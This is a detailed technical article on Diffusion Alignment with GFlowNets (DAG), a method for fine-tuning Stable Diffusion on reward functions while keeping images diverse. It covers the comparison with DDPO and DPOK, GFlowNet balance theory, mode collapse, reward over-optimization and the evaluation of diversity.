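# Dinghuai Zhang's work on aligning text-to-image diffusion models with GFlowNets

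## Before 2024: fine-tuning image models on a reward

Diffusion Alignment with GFlowNets (DAG) fine-tunes a text-to-image model to produce images that score well on a reward function but still differ from one another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment*. It combines reinforcement learning on image generators, which grew quickly in 2023, with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), models that build objects step by step and produce each one with probability proportional to its reward.

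The lead author, Dinghuai Zhang, was a doctoral student in Yoshua Bengio's group at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Zhang worked on DAG as an intern at Apple and later joined Microsoft Research. In these papers, "alignment" means training a model to produce images that score well on a reward, a number representing human preference, visual appeal or fit to the prompt. The papers are technical work on image generation and contain no argument about risks from AI.

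### Denoising as a series of decisions

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps, and it learns to do so from images that someone has deliberately spoiled. Training starts from a real image x_0 and mixes in random Gaussian noise until, after T steps, nothing but noise remains. A shortcut formula gives the spoiled image at any step t directly:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

Here ε is pure noise, and the fixed numbers α_t and σ_t set how much of the image remains in x_t. The network predicts the clean image from x_t and the step number, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise x_T and removes noise step by step until it reaches x_0. At each step it draws the slightly cleaner x_{t−1} from a Gaussian. The network computes the Gaussian's centre from x_t and the prompt, and the sampler fixes its width in advance.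 Stable Diffusion, the open model that Zhang and the earlier groups fine-tuned, takes these steps on a compressed version of the image and then decodes the result.

This training teaches the model to imitate its dataset, which is often not what a user wants. One remedy is to sample many images, score them, and train the model on them with the ordinary loss, giving more weight to high-scoring images. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that, in theory, this method needs the probability that the model gives to a finished image. Nobody can compute that probability, because it sums over every noisy path that could have led to the image. The ordinary diffusion loss supplies only a bound on it.

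Their own method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), works with the steps instead. Each step is a draw from a known Gaussian, so its probability is exact and cheap to compute. In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state, takes an action and collects a reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that gives each action a probability. Under DDPO the state consists of the prompt c, the step number and the noisy image x_t. The action is the choice of x_{t−1}, and the denoising model is the policy. Every step earns zero except the last, which earns r(x_0, c), the score of the finished image. The gradient for training is then

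E[ r(x_0, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and E for an average over generated paths. In practice Black and colleagues rescaled the rewards for each prompt to have mean zero. An image that beats the average for its prompt therefore makes every step on its path more likely, and a worse one makes them less likely.

DDPO uses only the reward's output, so it works with almost any scorer. Black and colleagues used the size of the compressed image file, a predictor of aesthetic quality fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and the similarity between the prompt and a description of the image by LLaVA, a vision-language model. On file size and aesthetics, DDPO reached higher rewards than weighted retraining for the same number of reward queries. It could also improve results on prompts where the pretrained model never succeeded, such as "a dolphin riding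 a bike". Training on that prompt alone would have given the model no successes to learn from, but what it learned from other animals and activities carried over to it.

Because the reward arrives only at the end, the same number multiplies all fifty terms of the sum, whether a step settled the composition or only sharpened an edge. This makes it hard to tell which steps improved the image. Zhang and colleagues cited this slow credit assignment as one reason for trying something other than reinforcement learning.

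Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, independently arrived at the same decision process and added a penalty for straying from the pretrained model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Ideally it would compare the distributions of finished images from the fine-tuned and pretrained models, but that divergence again has no closed form. DPOK therefore adds up the divergences between the two models at each denoising step, and Fan and colleagues proved that this sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images.

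Fine-tuning on a reward can correct how a model interprets a prompt. In DPOK's experiments, the original Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey when given the prompt "Four roses", because a whiskey brand has that name. After fine-tuning with ImageReward, a scorer built from human judgments of images, the model began to draw flowers, and the score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

### Mode collapse and reward hacking

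Training on a reward can go wrong in two ways that are easy to run together.

Mode collapse is a loss of diversity, as when someone asks for a hundred pictures of a dog and gets near-copies of a few. Maximizing reward alone leads to it. Suppose a model divides its output between an image that scores 1.0 and another that scores 0.9. Shifting probability to the higher-scoring image always raises the average, and a pure reward objective has no term that favors keeping both. Zhang and colleagues observed that perfect training on the DDPO decision process would leave a model that follows only the path with the largest reward.

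Real training stops well short of that, so the symptoms appear gradually. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey of later reinforcement learning methods, trace them to biases in reward models, which give higher scores to certain styles, compositions or colour schemes, so outputs drift toward those. In pictures of several people, the faces may all look alike. Black and colleagues saw a similar but milder effect when they trained on LLaVA's descriptions. Nearly all the samples turned cartoon-like, although no one had asked for cartoons. They suspected either that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily or that animals doing human chores mostly appear in the pretraining data as illustrations. The images matched their prompts better, but their range of styles narrowed.

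Reward hacking, or over-optimization, means that the score goes up while the images get worse. Liu and colleagues list artifacts, oversaturated colours and a reward that keeps climbing late in training among the signs. When Black and colleagues rewarded large file sizes, the model ended up producing high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. When they rewarded the right number of animals, as judged by LLaVA, the model learned to write the number into the picture. One image has "sixx ttutttas" lettered above eight turtles. The lettering worked because LLaVA misjudged the images. The noise images really were large files, since noise is hard to compress, and the only problem was that nobody cared about file size itself.

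Fan and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, using a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". With the penalty, the model kept both a high reward and a high aesthetic score, while without it the model could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues used no such penalty and reported higher scores than DPOK on all four prompts they compared. But they took the DPOK numbers from its paper and kept most of their own training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. On "four wolves in the park", they found that training on ImageReward began to lower the score from a separate aesthetic predictor within 25,000 queries. They therefore picked by hand the last checkpoint before the images deteriorated, citing earlier work suggesting that KL penalties may achieve no more than stopping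 early does.

### GFlowNets

Another response to mode collapse is to stop maximizing the reward. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, proposed the GFlowNet for problems that call for many good candidates, and tested it on molecule design. A GFlowNet is trained to generate each object x with probability proportional to a positive reward R(x), so an object with twice the reward should appear twice as often, and objects with lower rewards should still appear. *GFlowState* (2026), a paper on visualizing GFlowNet training, illustrates this with a toy example from the original work, in which an agent walks on a grid, can stop anywhere, and finds the high rewards near the corners. A well-trained GFlowNet visits all the corners, whereas a pure maximizer can settle in one.

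The theory pictures water running through pipes. All the water enters at one starting state s_0, passes through partly built objects and drains out at the finished ones, and the amount that drains at x must equal R(x). Three functions describe the system:

- The flow function F(s) gives the amount of water that passes through state s.
- The forward policy P_F(s'|s) gives the share of the water at s that goes on to s'.
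- The backward policy P_B(s|s') gives the share of the water at s' that came from s.

Detailed balance requires these functions to agree about every pipe:

F(s)P_F(s'|s) = F(s')P_B(s|s')

Both sides measure the water in the pipe from s to s'. If 6 units pass through s and a third of them go to s', the pipe carries 2 units. If 8 units pass through s', a quarter of them must have come from s.

It takes only a few lines to see why this local check gives the right result overall. Write the equation for each step of a path from s_0 to x and multiply them together. The flows at the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

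F(s_0) · (product of the P_F terms) = R(x) · (product of the P_B terms)

Summed over all paths that end at x, the forward products equal the probability of generating x, and the backward products equal 1 because all the water at x came along one of these paths. So the probability of x is R(x)/F(s_0), which is proportional to its reward. F(s_0) is the total reward of all objects, and nobody has to know it in advance.

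In a GFlowNet, the backward policy splits a fixed amount, R(x), among the paths that lead to an object x. Zhang and colleagues compared this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also aims for varied outcomes but spreads its probability over whole paths. That method counts an object once for every path that reaches it, and for images, which can be reached by a continuum of noisy paths, the count is infinite.

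Zhang had already connected this framework to image generation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Generative Models with GFlowNets and Beyond*, a paper with Ricky Chen, Nikolay Malkin and Yoshua Bengio, showed that a diffusion model is a special kind of GFlowNet. The states are the noisy images, each labelled with its step number so that no path can visit a state twice. The denoising step p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t) is the forward policy, and the fixed noising step q(x_t|x_{t−1}) is the backward policy. (The names can mislead, because the diffusion literature calls noising the "forward" process.) Detailed balance becomes

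F(x_t) p_θ(x_{t−1}|x_t) = F(x_{t−1}) q(x_t|x_{t−1}), with F(x_0) = R(x_0)

The 2022 paper also showed that the usual denoising objective is equivalent to a GFlowNet objective whose target is the training data. The same GFlowNet framework can therefore be used with a different target. DAG does this by turning the balance equation into a training loss with an external reward at x_0.

### Three targets and four images

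The methods so far differ in the distribution that a perfectly trained model would sample from. Plain DDPO aims at pure maximization, which puts all probability on the best score. GFlowNet training in its basic form aims at the reward-proportional target,

p(x) ∝ R(x)^β = exp(β r(x))

where β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the distribution favours high scores. A KL penalty leads somewhere else again. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, a tutorial, show that maximizing the average reward minus α times the KL divergence from the pretrained model has the optimum

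p(x) ∝ p_pretrained(x) exp(r(x)/α)

This is the prior-tilted target with β = 1/α, which reweights the pretrained model's distribution by the reward. If the prior is uniform over all images, this target reduces to the reward-proportional one.

A made-up example with only four possible images shows how much the choice matters. Images A and B are both good, and C is an ordinary picture with a low score. D is junk whose reward is too high, and the pretrained model would almost never produce it.

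| Image | Reward r | Pretrained model | Pure maximization | Reward-proportional, β = 5 | Prior-tilted, β = 5 | Prior-tilted, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30% | 0% | 31% | 61% | 12% |
| B | 0.9 | 30% | 0% | 19% | 37% | under 0.001% |
| C | 0.2 | 39.99% | 0% | 1% | 1.5% | about 0% |
| D (junk) | 1.1 | 0.01% | 100% | 50% | 0.03% | 88% |

A model trained purely to maximize reward produces D every time, which is both mode collapse and reward hacking. If D is removed from the list, it produces A every time. This is no longer reward hacking, but it is still mode collapse, because B is nearly as good and never appears.

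The reward-proportional target at β = 5 still produces both A and B, but half its output is junk, so it is both diverse and hacked. The problem gets worse if many different images are junk, as surely they are among all possible arrangements of pixels. With a hundred different images like D, each scoring 1.1, 99% of the output would be junk, though varied. The prior-tilted target would barely change, provided the pretrained model still gave the hundred images a combined probability of 0.01%.

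So diversity and protection from reward hacking are different properties, and a method can have one without the other. Sampling in proportion to reward protects the runner-up. It offers no defence against an image whose reward is wrong. That defence comes from the pretrained model's opinion of what images look like, and it has a limit. Under the prior-tilted target, the odds of D against A are

(0.0001 / 0.3) · exp(β · (1.1 − 1.0))

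The pretrained model lowers D's odds by a factor of 3,000 at any β, while the reward's error of a tenth of a point raises them by a factor that grows exponentially with β. The two factors are equal at a β of about 80. At β = 100, the error multiplies D's odds by 22,000, so D makes up 88% of the output. B almost disappears because its reward is a tenth of a point lower than A's, and β magnifies that gap in the same way.

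The effect of β depends on its product with the gaps between rewards, so no value is large or small in itself. The example uses 100 because Zhang and colleagues used that value for DAG. They derived DAG for the reward-proportional target, but remarked that in practice the prior-tilted target makes sense for keeping images reasonable.

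## June 2024: how Diffusion Alignment with GFlowNets works

Zhang and colleagues posted DAG as a preprint on 2 June 2024, and Foundation Models in the Wild, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, accepted it. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the revised paper in December. Zhang and colleagues criticized reinforcement learning for slow credit assignment, mode collapse, and training image generators that often produce poor images. DAG gives every denoising step its own learning signal to address slow credit assignment, and it replaces pure maximization with the reward-proportional target to address mode collapse. It has no separate remedy for poor images, because the reward is the only measure of quality in that target.

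### From the balance equation to a loss

As in Zhang's 2022 paper, the denoising step p_θ is the forward policy and the fixed noising step q is the backward policy. A second network with parameters φ estimates the flow F. If detailed balance held perfectly, the logarithms of its two sides would be equal at every step. DAG-DB, the first variant, measures the gap between them:

b = log F_φ(x_t, t) + log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) − log F_φ(x_{t−1}, t−1) − log q(x_t | x_{t−1})

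Training minimizes b² over the steps that the model takes while generating images. The terms do different jobs:

- log p_θ is the log-probability density of the denoising step. Since the step is Gaussian, it depends on the squared distance between x_{t−1} and the centre that the model predicted.
- log q is the log-density with which adding noise to x_{t−1} would have given x_t. It has no parameters to train.
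- The two flow terms come from the second network, which takes in the noisy image, the step number and the prompt and returns a single number. Zhang and colleagues built it like the downsampling half of a U-Net, the type of network that does the denoising in Stable Diffusion.

The reward enters at the last step, where βr(x_0) replaces log F_φ(x_0, 0). When b is negative, the denoising step has too little probability for the flow at x_{t-1}, so training raises both p_θ for that step and the flow estimate at x_t. These updates carry information about the reward back from x_0 towards the noise. This is slow with fifty steps, because an untrained flow network can't predict which noisy images will lead to high-reward images.

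### Scoring a guess of the finished image

An existing GFlowNet technique called forward-looking writes the flow as F(x_t) = F̃(x_t)R(x_t), so the network only has to learn the correction F̃. This helps when the reward of a half-built object is informative, but an image scorer gives little useful information about a picture that is mostly noise.

Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the model's current guess of the clean image, x̂_θ(x_t), which a diffusion model computes at every step anyway. The flow becomes

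F_φ(x_t, t) = F̃_φ(x_t, t) · exp(β r(x̂_θ(x_t)))

with F̃ fixed at 1 for the finished image. Put into the balance gap, this gives

b = log F̃_φ(x_t, t) − log F̃_φ(x_{t−1}, t−1) + log p_θ − log q − β[ r(x̂_θ(x_{t−1})) − r(x̂_θ(x_t)) ]

The term in square brackets is how much one denoising step improved the score of the guess. If a step raises the score from 5.0 to 5.1, then at β = 100 it contributes −10 to b, which pushes training to make the step more likely. DDPO would instead multiply all fifty steps by the same final score.

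The guess can get a misleading score. If a noisy image could become either of two sharp pictures, the guess is a blurred average of them, which the scorer may rate poorly even if it would rate both pictures highly. Uehara and colleagues warn that the error from scoring the average can be large, and that drawing more samples does not remove it. Methods that use the guess as their final estimate keep that error. In DAG, the learned F̃ can correct it, so a poor guess should slow training without changing the target. DAG also has to score the guess at each of the fifty steps, while DDPO needs only one score per image.

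The loss covers one step at a time mainly to save memory. Other GFlowNet losses span several steps or the whole path, which carries the reward back to earlier steps faster. But training must store the denoising network's intermediate results for every step in the loss, and Zhang and colleagues could fit only eight single steps per batch on a GPU. A two-step loss would have halved the batch. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, a later paper Zhang co-wrote, describe the same memory problem with whole-path losses, which must either hold the full sequence in memory or take time to recompute it.

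### DAG-KL

The second variant starts from the same equation, rearranged to isolate the denoising step:

p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = F_φ(x_{t−1}, t−1) q(x_t | x_{t−1}) / F_φ(x_t, t)

DAG-KL treats the right-hand side as a target distribution for x_{t−1} and minimizes the KL divergence from p_θ to it. The log-ratio of the two sides is b again, so the divergence is just the average of b over steps drawn from the model. Its gradient with respect to θ has two parts by the product rule:

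∫ b ∇p_θ dx_{t−1} + ∫ p_θ ∇log p_θ dx_{t−1}

The second integral equals ∇∫p_θ, which is the gradient of the constant 1 and therefore zero. In the first, ∇p_θ can be rewritten as p_θ∇log p_θ. What remains is

E[ b · ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

This has the form of the DDPO gradient, with −b for each step in place of the final reward. It also equals half the average gradient of b², since the derivative of b² with respect to θ is 2b∇log p_θ. So DAG-KL and DAG-DB update the denoising model in the same direction on average, as long as the steps come from the current model.

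In practice they soon come from a slightly older one. Zhang and colleagues generated 512 paths at a time and then made eight updates before generating more. Squaring the gap remains valid for steps from any source, but the KL gradient does not. DAG-KL therefore borrows a safeguard from proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With ρ as the ratio of the step's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it, the loss is

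max( b·ρ, b·clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) )

Minimizing the loss raises ρ if b is negative and lowers it if b is positive. The gradient becomes zero once ρ rises above 1+ε in the first case or falls below 1−ε in the second. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 0.0001, so a single batch can change the probability of each step only very slightly.

### The training loop

Both variants run the same loop:

1. The current model generates images for a batch of prompts and stores every noisy image along the way.
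2. For each stored step, the scorer rates the guesses before and after it, and the two networks supply the other terms of b.
3. DAG-DB updates the denoising model and the flow network together by reducing b². DAG-KL updates the flow network by reducing b² and the denoising model with the clipped loss.
4. The updated model generates a new batch.

Two additions keep training stable. β rises linearly from 0 to 100 over the first half of training, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from the one that generated the latest batch. Because that reference model changes as training proceeds, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but does not tie it to the original Stable Diffusion.

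### Does the target exist?

Zhang and colleagues' objection to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, was that it counts an image once for every noisy path that leads to it. Their appendix adds up the probabilities of those paths, each proportional to R(x_0):

p(x_0) ∝ ∫ R(x_0) dx_1 … dx_T = R(x_0) · ∫ 1 dx_1 … dx_T

The last integral is the volume of the space of paths, which is infinite. A GFlowNet replaces the 1 in that integral with the product of the noising densities q(x_t | x_{t−1}). That product integrates to 1 for every image, so only R(x_0) is left.

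This settles the integral over paths, but a probability distribution also needs a finite integral over images, which the reward-proportional target lacks. In Stable Diffusion, x_0 is a compressed image of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, with no mathematical bound on their values. The scorer is applied to the decoded picture, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range, so a continuous scorer has a lowest possible score m, and R(x_0)^β is at least exp(βm) everywhere. A function that never drops below a positive constant has an infinite integral over an unbounded space, so no distribution can be proportional to it. GFlowNet theory excludes such cases. *A theory of continuous generative flow networks* (2023), which Zhang co-wrote, equates the flow at the source with the total reward, and *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (2026) defines the target as a finite measure.

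Suppose the reward is constant, with R = 1 for every image, so the target distribution is flat. A flow that is the same for all x_t at a given step then satisfies every single-step balance equation. But the sampler starts from Gaussian noise, which does not match a flat flow at x_T, so the model ends up producing a very wide Gaussian instead of the flat target.

One solution is to confine the images to a bounded region, but this also removes the objection to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The volume of paths becomes finite and is the same for every image, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, describe the finite version of the problem, in which maximum-entropy reinforcement learning without a correction samples x in proportion to n(x)R(x), where n(x) is the number of paths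 to x. For molecules, n(x) varies widely because some can be assembled in many more orders than others. In denoising, any sequence of noisy images can end in any picture, so the number of paths doesn't favour any particular one.

Even in a bounded space, the noising densities are useful because they make the target consist of paths that look like the noising process in reverse, which the pretrained model already produces. Without them, all paths to an image would count equally, including those whose noisy images are unrelated to the final image, and no ordinary denoiser could follow such paths. The other way to get a finite integral is to weight the reward by the pretrained model, as the prior-tilted target does, provided the reward has an upper limit.

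DAG still runs because it starts from Stable Diffusion, computes the loss only on images that the current model generates, and stops after a fixed number of rounds. The images a fine-tuned model generates therefore depend partly on the starting model and the stopping point, as well as on the reward.

### How far is this from reinforcement learning?

Not very far, it turns out. Tiapkin and colleagues proved that training a GFlowNet with a fixed backward policy is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with one extra reward, log P_B, at every step. In the notation of denoising, the agent maximizes

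E[ β r(x_0) + Σ_t log q(x_t | x_{t−1}) − Σ_t log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

The first term is the usual reward, the second the extra reward, and the third the entropy bonus. The optimal value function is the logarithm of the flow. In reinforcement learning, this function measures how much reward an agent can still expect from a state. The detailed-balance loss matches a known form of soft Q-learning, apart from technical details such as how the algorithm stores past experience. Their proof covers finite, discrete problems, and they left the continuous case for later work.

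They also attributed earlier reports that reinforcement learning did badly on GFlowNet problems to experiments that left out the extra reward and used the wrong weight for the entropy bonus. With both errors corrected, Munchausen DQN, an existing algorithm, matched a toy distribution on a grid faster than detailed balance did. On a molecule problem with about 10^16 states, it tracked the reward more closely and found more distinct good molecules.

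Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the connection in a remark on DAG-KL, citing *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024), which derives the same kind of correction. Liu, Xiao and colleagues restated the theorem with β included. They argue for keeping the GFlowNet framework because it leads naturally to the extra reward, which is far from obvious when starting from reinforcement learning. They also argue that this reward anchors the solution to the noising process and should make training easier. They add that the equivalence does not cover a learned backward policy. This is a fair point about GFlowNets in general, but the equivalence does cover DAG, because DAG keeps its noising process fixed.

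A related dispute concerns relative trajectory balance, a GFlowNet loss that Siddarth Venkatraman and colleagues introduced in 2024, at about the same time as DAG. It covers a whole path at once and aims at the prior-tilted target. Its loss is the square of

log Z + Σ_t log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) − Σ_t log p_pretrained(x_{t−1} | x_t) − β r(x_0)

where Z is a learned estimate of the total. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, showed that this is a reinforcement learning loss from 2018 under another name. Trust-PCL trains a policy with a KL penalty of weight α = 1/β, and its loss is exactly α² times the one above once α log Z takes the role of the value of the starting state. No extra reward is needed, because the pretrained model replaces the noising process as the reference. Yoshua Bengio, a co-inventor of GFlowNets, is an author of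 both the 2024 loss and the 2025 proof.

The proof also called an experiment into question. Venkatraman and colleagues had taken a model that samples evenly from 25 Gaussians in the plane and fine-tuned it towards a different, weighted mixture. They reported that relative trajectory balance recovered this target, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning missed some of its modes. Deleu and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning runs had used exp(r) as the reward instead of r, which the theory calls for, so the runs had been training towards a different distribution. With the correct reward and the same exploratory training data as relative trajectory balance, a simple policy-gradient method recovered the target equally well. Because they changed both the reward and the data, the reward error may not explain the whole gap. They expect relative trajectory balance, the more advanced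 loss, to show clearer benefits on harder problems.

These results narrow what can be claimed for DAG. It differs from DDPO in its target, its extra reward and its separate signal for each step, and all three can be described as reinforcement learning.

### Constant entropy and collapsing diversity

Zhang and colleagues point out in the same remark that the entropy bonus in the objective above contributes nothing, because every denoising step is a Gaussian whose width the sampler fixes, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its width. Any protection DAG has against collapse must therefore come from the extra reward, log q. That term is highest when a step leaves the image nearly unchanged, apart from a fixed rescaling. A model that turns every sample of starting noise into the same picture has to change most of them a lot, so it loses reward at each step.

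Two years later, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed the practical consequence in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*. They trained flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models, with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several images for the same prompt. The entropy of each step stayed constant throughout training while the images grew more alike. On FLUX.dev, a diversity score based on visual features fell from 0.70 to 0.54, or to 0.53 with the standard entropy bonus. When they measured entropy in the feature space of an image scorer instead, the same kind of bonus kept diversity at 0.69, with a small loss in reward. They saw the same failure with DDPO, where a modest entropy bonus did not stop the decline in diversity and a larger one made training unstable.

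The entropy of a whole path is the entropy of the final image plus the entropy of the route given that image. When a model collapses, many different noises lead to the same image, so the image entropy falls and the route entropy rises by the same amount. The total does not change, so a bonus for path entropy does not penalize the loss of image diversity.

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the form of the policy gradient. Each update moves the model towards its previous version reweighted by reward, by reducing a KL divergence that tolerates missing modes. Because an ordinary policy gradient reweights the latest model in every round, the concentration compounds. DAG-KL reduces the same type of divergence, but DAG's target, p(x) ∝ R(x)^β, stays fixed once β has reached its final value. Even so, at β = 100 this target makes an image that scores 0.03 below another about twenty times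 less likely.

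## What the 2024 experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used DDPO as their main baseline. They trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each run used eight A100 GPUs and lasted 100 epochs. The model generated 512 images per epoch, or 51,200 per run, with 50 denoising steps per image. Most settings came from the public DDPO code.

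The five rewards came with different prompts:

| Reward | What it scores | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | Visual appeal, predicted from human ratings | 45 simple animal prompts |
| ImageReward | Fit to the prompt, learned from human judgments | DrawBench, a set of test prompts from Google |
| HPSv2 | Fit to the prompt, learned from human preferences | Photo and painting prompts from the HPSv2 dataset |
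| Compressibility | Small file size | ImageNet class names |
| Incompressibility | Large file size | ImageNet class names |

### Learning speed

Both variants of DAG learned faster than DDPO on all five rewards for the same number of generated images. On the aesthetic reward, DAG-DB and DAG-KL both finished at 7.66 and DDPO at 6.32. DPOK, which penalizes straying from the pretrained model, finished at 6.19.

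Comparing the methods by number of generated images favours DAG, because it scores a guess at the final image at every step. If training uses every step, a full run of DAG takes about 2.6 million reward scores, compared with 51,200 for DDPO. The difference hardly matters when the scorer is a small network on the same GPU. But if the methods were compared by number of reward queries, as Black and colleagues did, DAG's lead would shrink or disappear.

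An ablation on the aesthetic reward shows that DAG depends on these intermediate scores. Zhang and colleagues trained one version that scored the noisy image itself instead of the model's guess at the clean image, and another that used no intermediate scores. Neither learned effectively compared with the full method, so the balance equation alone doesn't explain DAG's speed. They didn't give DDPO the same intermediate scores, so it's unclear how much of DAG's lead comes from the scores and how much from the GFlowNet loss.

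The sample images are consistent with the higher scores. Given "a counter top with food sitting on some towels", the original model and DDPO left out the food or put it somewhere else, while both DAG variants placed it on the towels. For a computer room with "large glass double doors", the original model and DDPO drew no double doors, DAG-DB sometimes failed too, and DAG-KL usually succeeded. These are a few chosen prompts, and the fine-tuned models had been trained to raise their HPSv2 score, which rewards this kind of match.

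DAG optimized bad rewards just as closely. When rewarded for small files, it produced smooth pictures with few colours, and when rewarded for large files, it added high-frequency noise, as DDPO had done for Black and colleagues. Training on the aesthetic score made pictures more vibrant and slightly more saturated. Zhang and colleagues thought the extra saturation matched what people find attractive in pictures, but heavier saturation is also a known sign of reward hacking.

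### A test with four kinds of vehicle

The clearest case of mode collapse comes from a much smaller model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. The reward was the probability, according to a separate classifier, that an image belonged to one of the four vehicle classes (cars, trucks, ships and planes).

After training, DDPO generated only one kind of plane. DAG-DB generated vehicles from different classes, and DAG-KL's samples looked much the same as DAG-DB's. Both DDPO and DAG achieved an average log-probability above −0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99%. Their rewards were practically equal, which makes this a fairer comparison of diversity than most of the others.

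It also shows that DDPO can collapse even when collapse isn't needed to maximize the reward. A perfect car and a perfect plane earn the same reward here, so a model that drew all four classes could score as well as one that drew only planes. DDPO must have lost the other classes because of how it was trained, perhaps through the round-by-round compounding that Tan and colleagues described.

The test is easy for DAG, though, because many different images tie for the top score, and sampling in proportion to reward keeps all of them at any β. The evidence is a set of sample images, with no count of how often each class appeared.

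### What β = 100 means for real rewards

Most rewards don't have such ties, so small differences in score matter. At β = 100, an image with an aesthetic score 0.1 higher than another's is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely under the reward-proportional target, though few people could see a difference that small. An image at DAG's final average of 7.66 is about 10^58 times as likely as one at DDPO's 6.32.

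HPSv2 scores lie much closer together than aesthetic scores. A difference of 0.01 gives a ratio of only e, or about 2.7 to 1. In Zhang and colleagues' plot of HPSv2 reward against diversity, the reward axis runs from about 0.26 to 0.36, and that whole range gives the same ratio as a difference of 0.1 aesthetic points. The same β therefore favors higher-scoring images much more strongly under the aesthetic reward than under HPSv2.

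These ratios compare individual images, but how often a score appears also depends on how many images have it. If 22,000 times as many images scored 7.5 as scored 7.6, the two scores would appear equally often. A high β can therefore allow variety, but on the aesthetic reward an image has to score very close to the top, or share its score with an enormous number of other images, to appear at all.

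### Measuring diversity with two batches

Earlier GFlowNet papers often measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of objects. Zhang and colleagues rejected this for images because distances between lists of more than 10,000 numbers mean little. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) instead, which normally measures how closely generated images resemble real ones. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the features in two sets:

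FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2})

To measure diversity, Zhang and colleagues generated two independent batches of 2,048 images from the same fine-tuned model and calculated the FID between them. They treated a higher FID as more diversity.

This is an odd use of FID, because the true distance between a model and itself is zero, whether the model draws a thousand kinds of dog or one. The measured value is above zero only because a batch is finite. For n independent images per batch, the expected size of the first term is

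2 Tr(Σ) / n

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the features. A model that always drew the same image would score zero, and doubling every feature's deviation from its average would quadruple both terms. So the number does reflect spread, but it does so through sampling error, and with infinitely many images it would vanish for every model.

Unwanted differences between images, such as random artifacts, can raise the spread score as well as new poses or styles can. The score can also miss mode collapse within a prompt, because each batch covers many prompts. If a model draws nearly the same cat every time and nearly the same dog every time, the difference between cats and dogs still raises its score.

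By this measure DAG was more diverse than DDPO, with one exception. On HPSv2, DAG-DB scored 17.95 and DDPO 19.49.

Diversity usually falls as reward rises, so the choice of checkpoints affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues saved each model every ten epochs. For DDPO they used the last checkpoint, and for DAG the earliest one whose reward exceeded DDPO's final reward. This is a reasonable way to bring the rewards close together, and any remaining gap puts DAG at a disadvantage on diversity. But DDPO had trained for all 100 epochs, and if its reward levelled off early, the later epochs may have reduced its diversity for little gain in reward. An earlier DDPO checkpoint would then have been a stronger baseline.

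Under the rule, the table also doesn't describe fully trained DAG models. Because β was still rising during the first 50 epochs, a checkpoint from epoch 20 would have trained with a β of at most about 40. If DAG overtook DDPO that early, its diversity score was measured on a model that had never trained on the final target.

Zhang and colleagues plotted checkpoints from epoch 10 to epoch 90 for the HPSv2 reward, which avoided having to choose one. They concluded that DAG-KL offered a better trade-off between reward and diversity than DDPO, but didn't make this claim for DAG-DB. The plot covers only this reward and uses the same two-batch FID.

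### The December 2024 remeasurement

Liu and colleagues, including Zhang, tested DDPO and DAG-DB again as baselines for a new method in their paper on gradient-informed GFlowNets. They measured diversity as the variance of DreamSim features in batches of 64 images. DreamSim is a network trained to match human judgments of how similar two images look. For each prompt, they also calculated the FID between images from the fine-tuned and pretrained models, where a lower value means the fine-tuned model has stayed closer to the pretrained one. They ran each method for 200 updates with three random seeds and evaluated the checkpoint with the highest average reward.

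| Reward used for training | Model | Reward | DreamSim diversity (×100) | FID from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | Pretrained | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| Aesthetic | DDPO | 6.68 | 33.0 | 312 |
| Aesthetic | DAG-DB | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| HPSv2 | Pretrained | 0.238 | 37.8 | 563 |
| HPSv2 | DDPO | 0.252 | probably 34.9 (printed as 3.49) | 681 |
| HPSv2 | DAG-DB | 0.252 | 32.5 | 866 |

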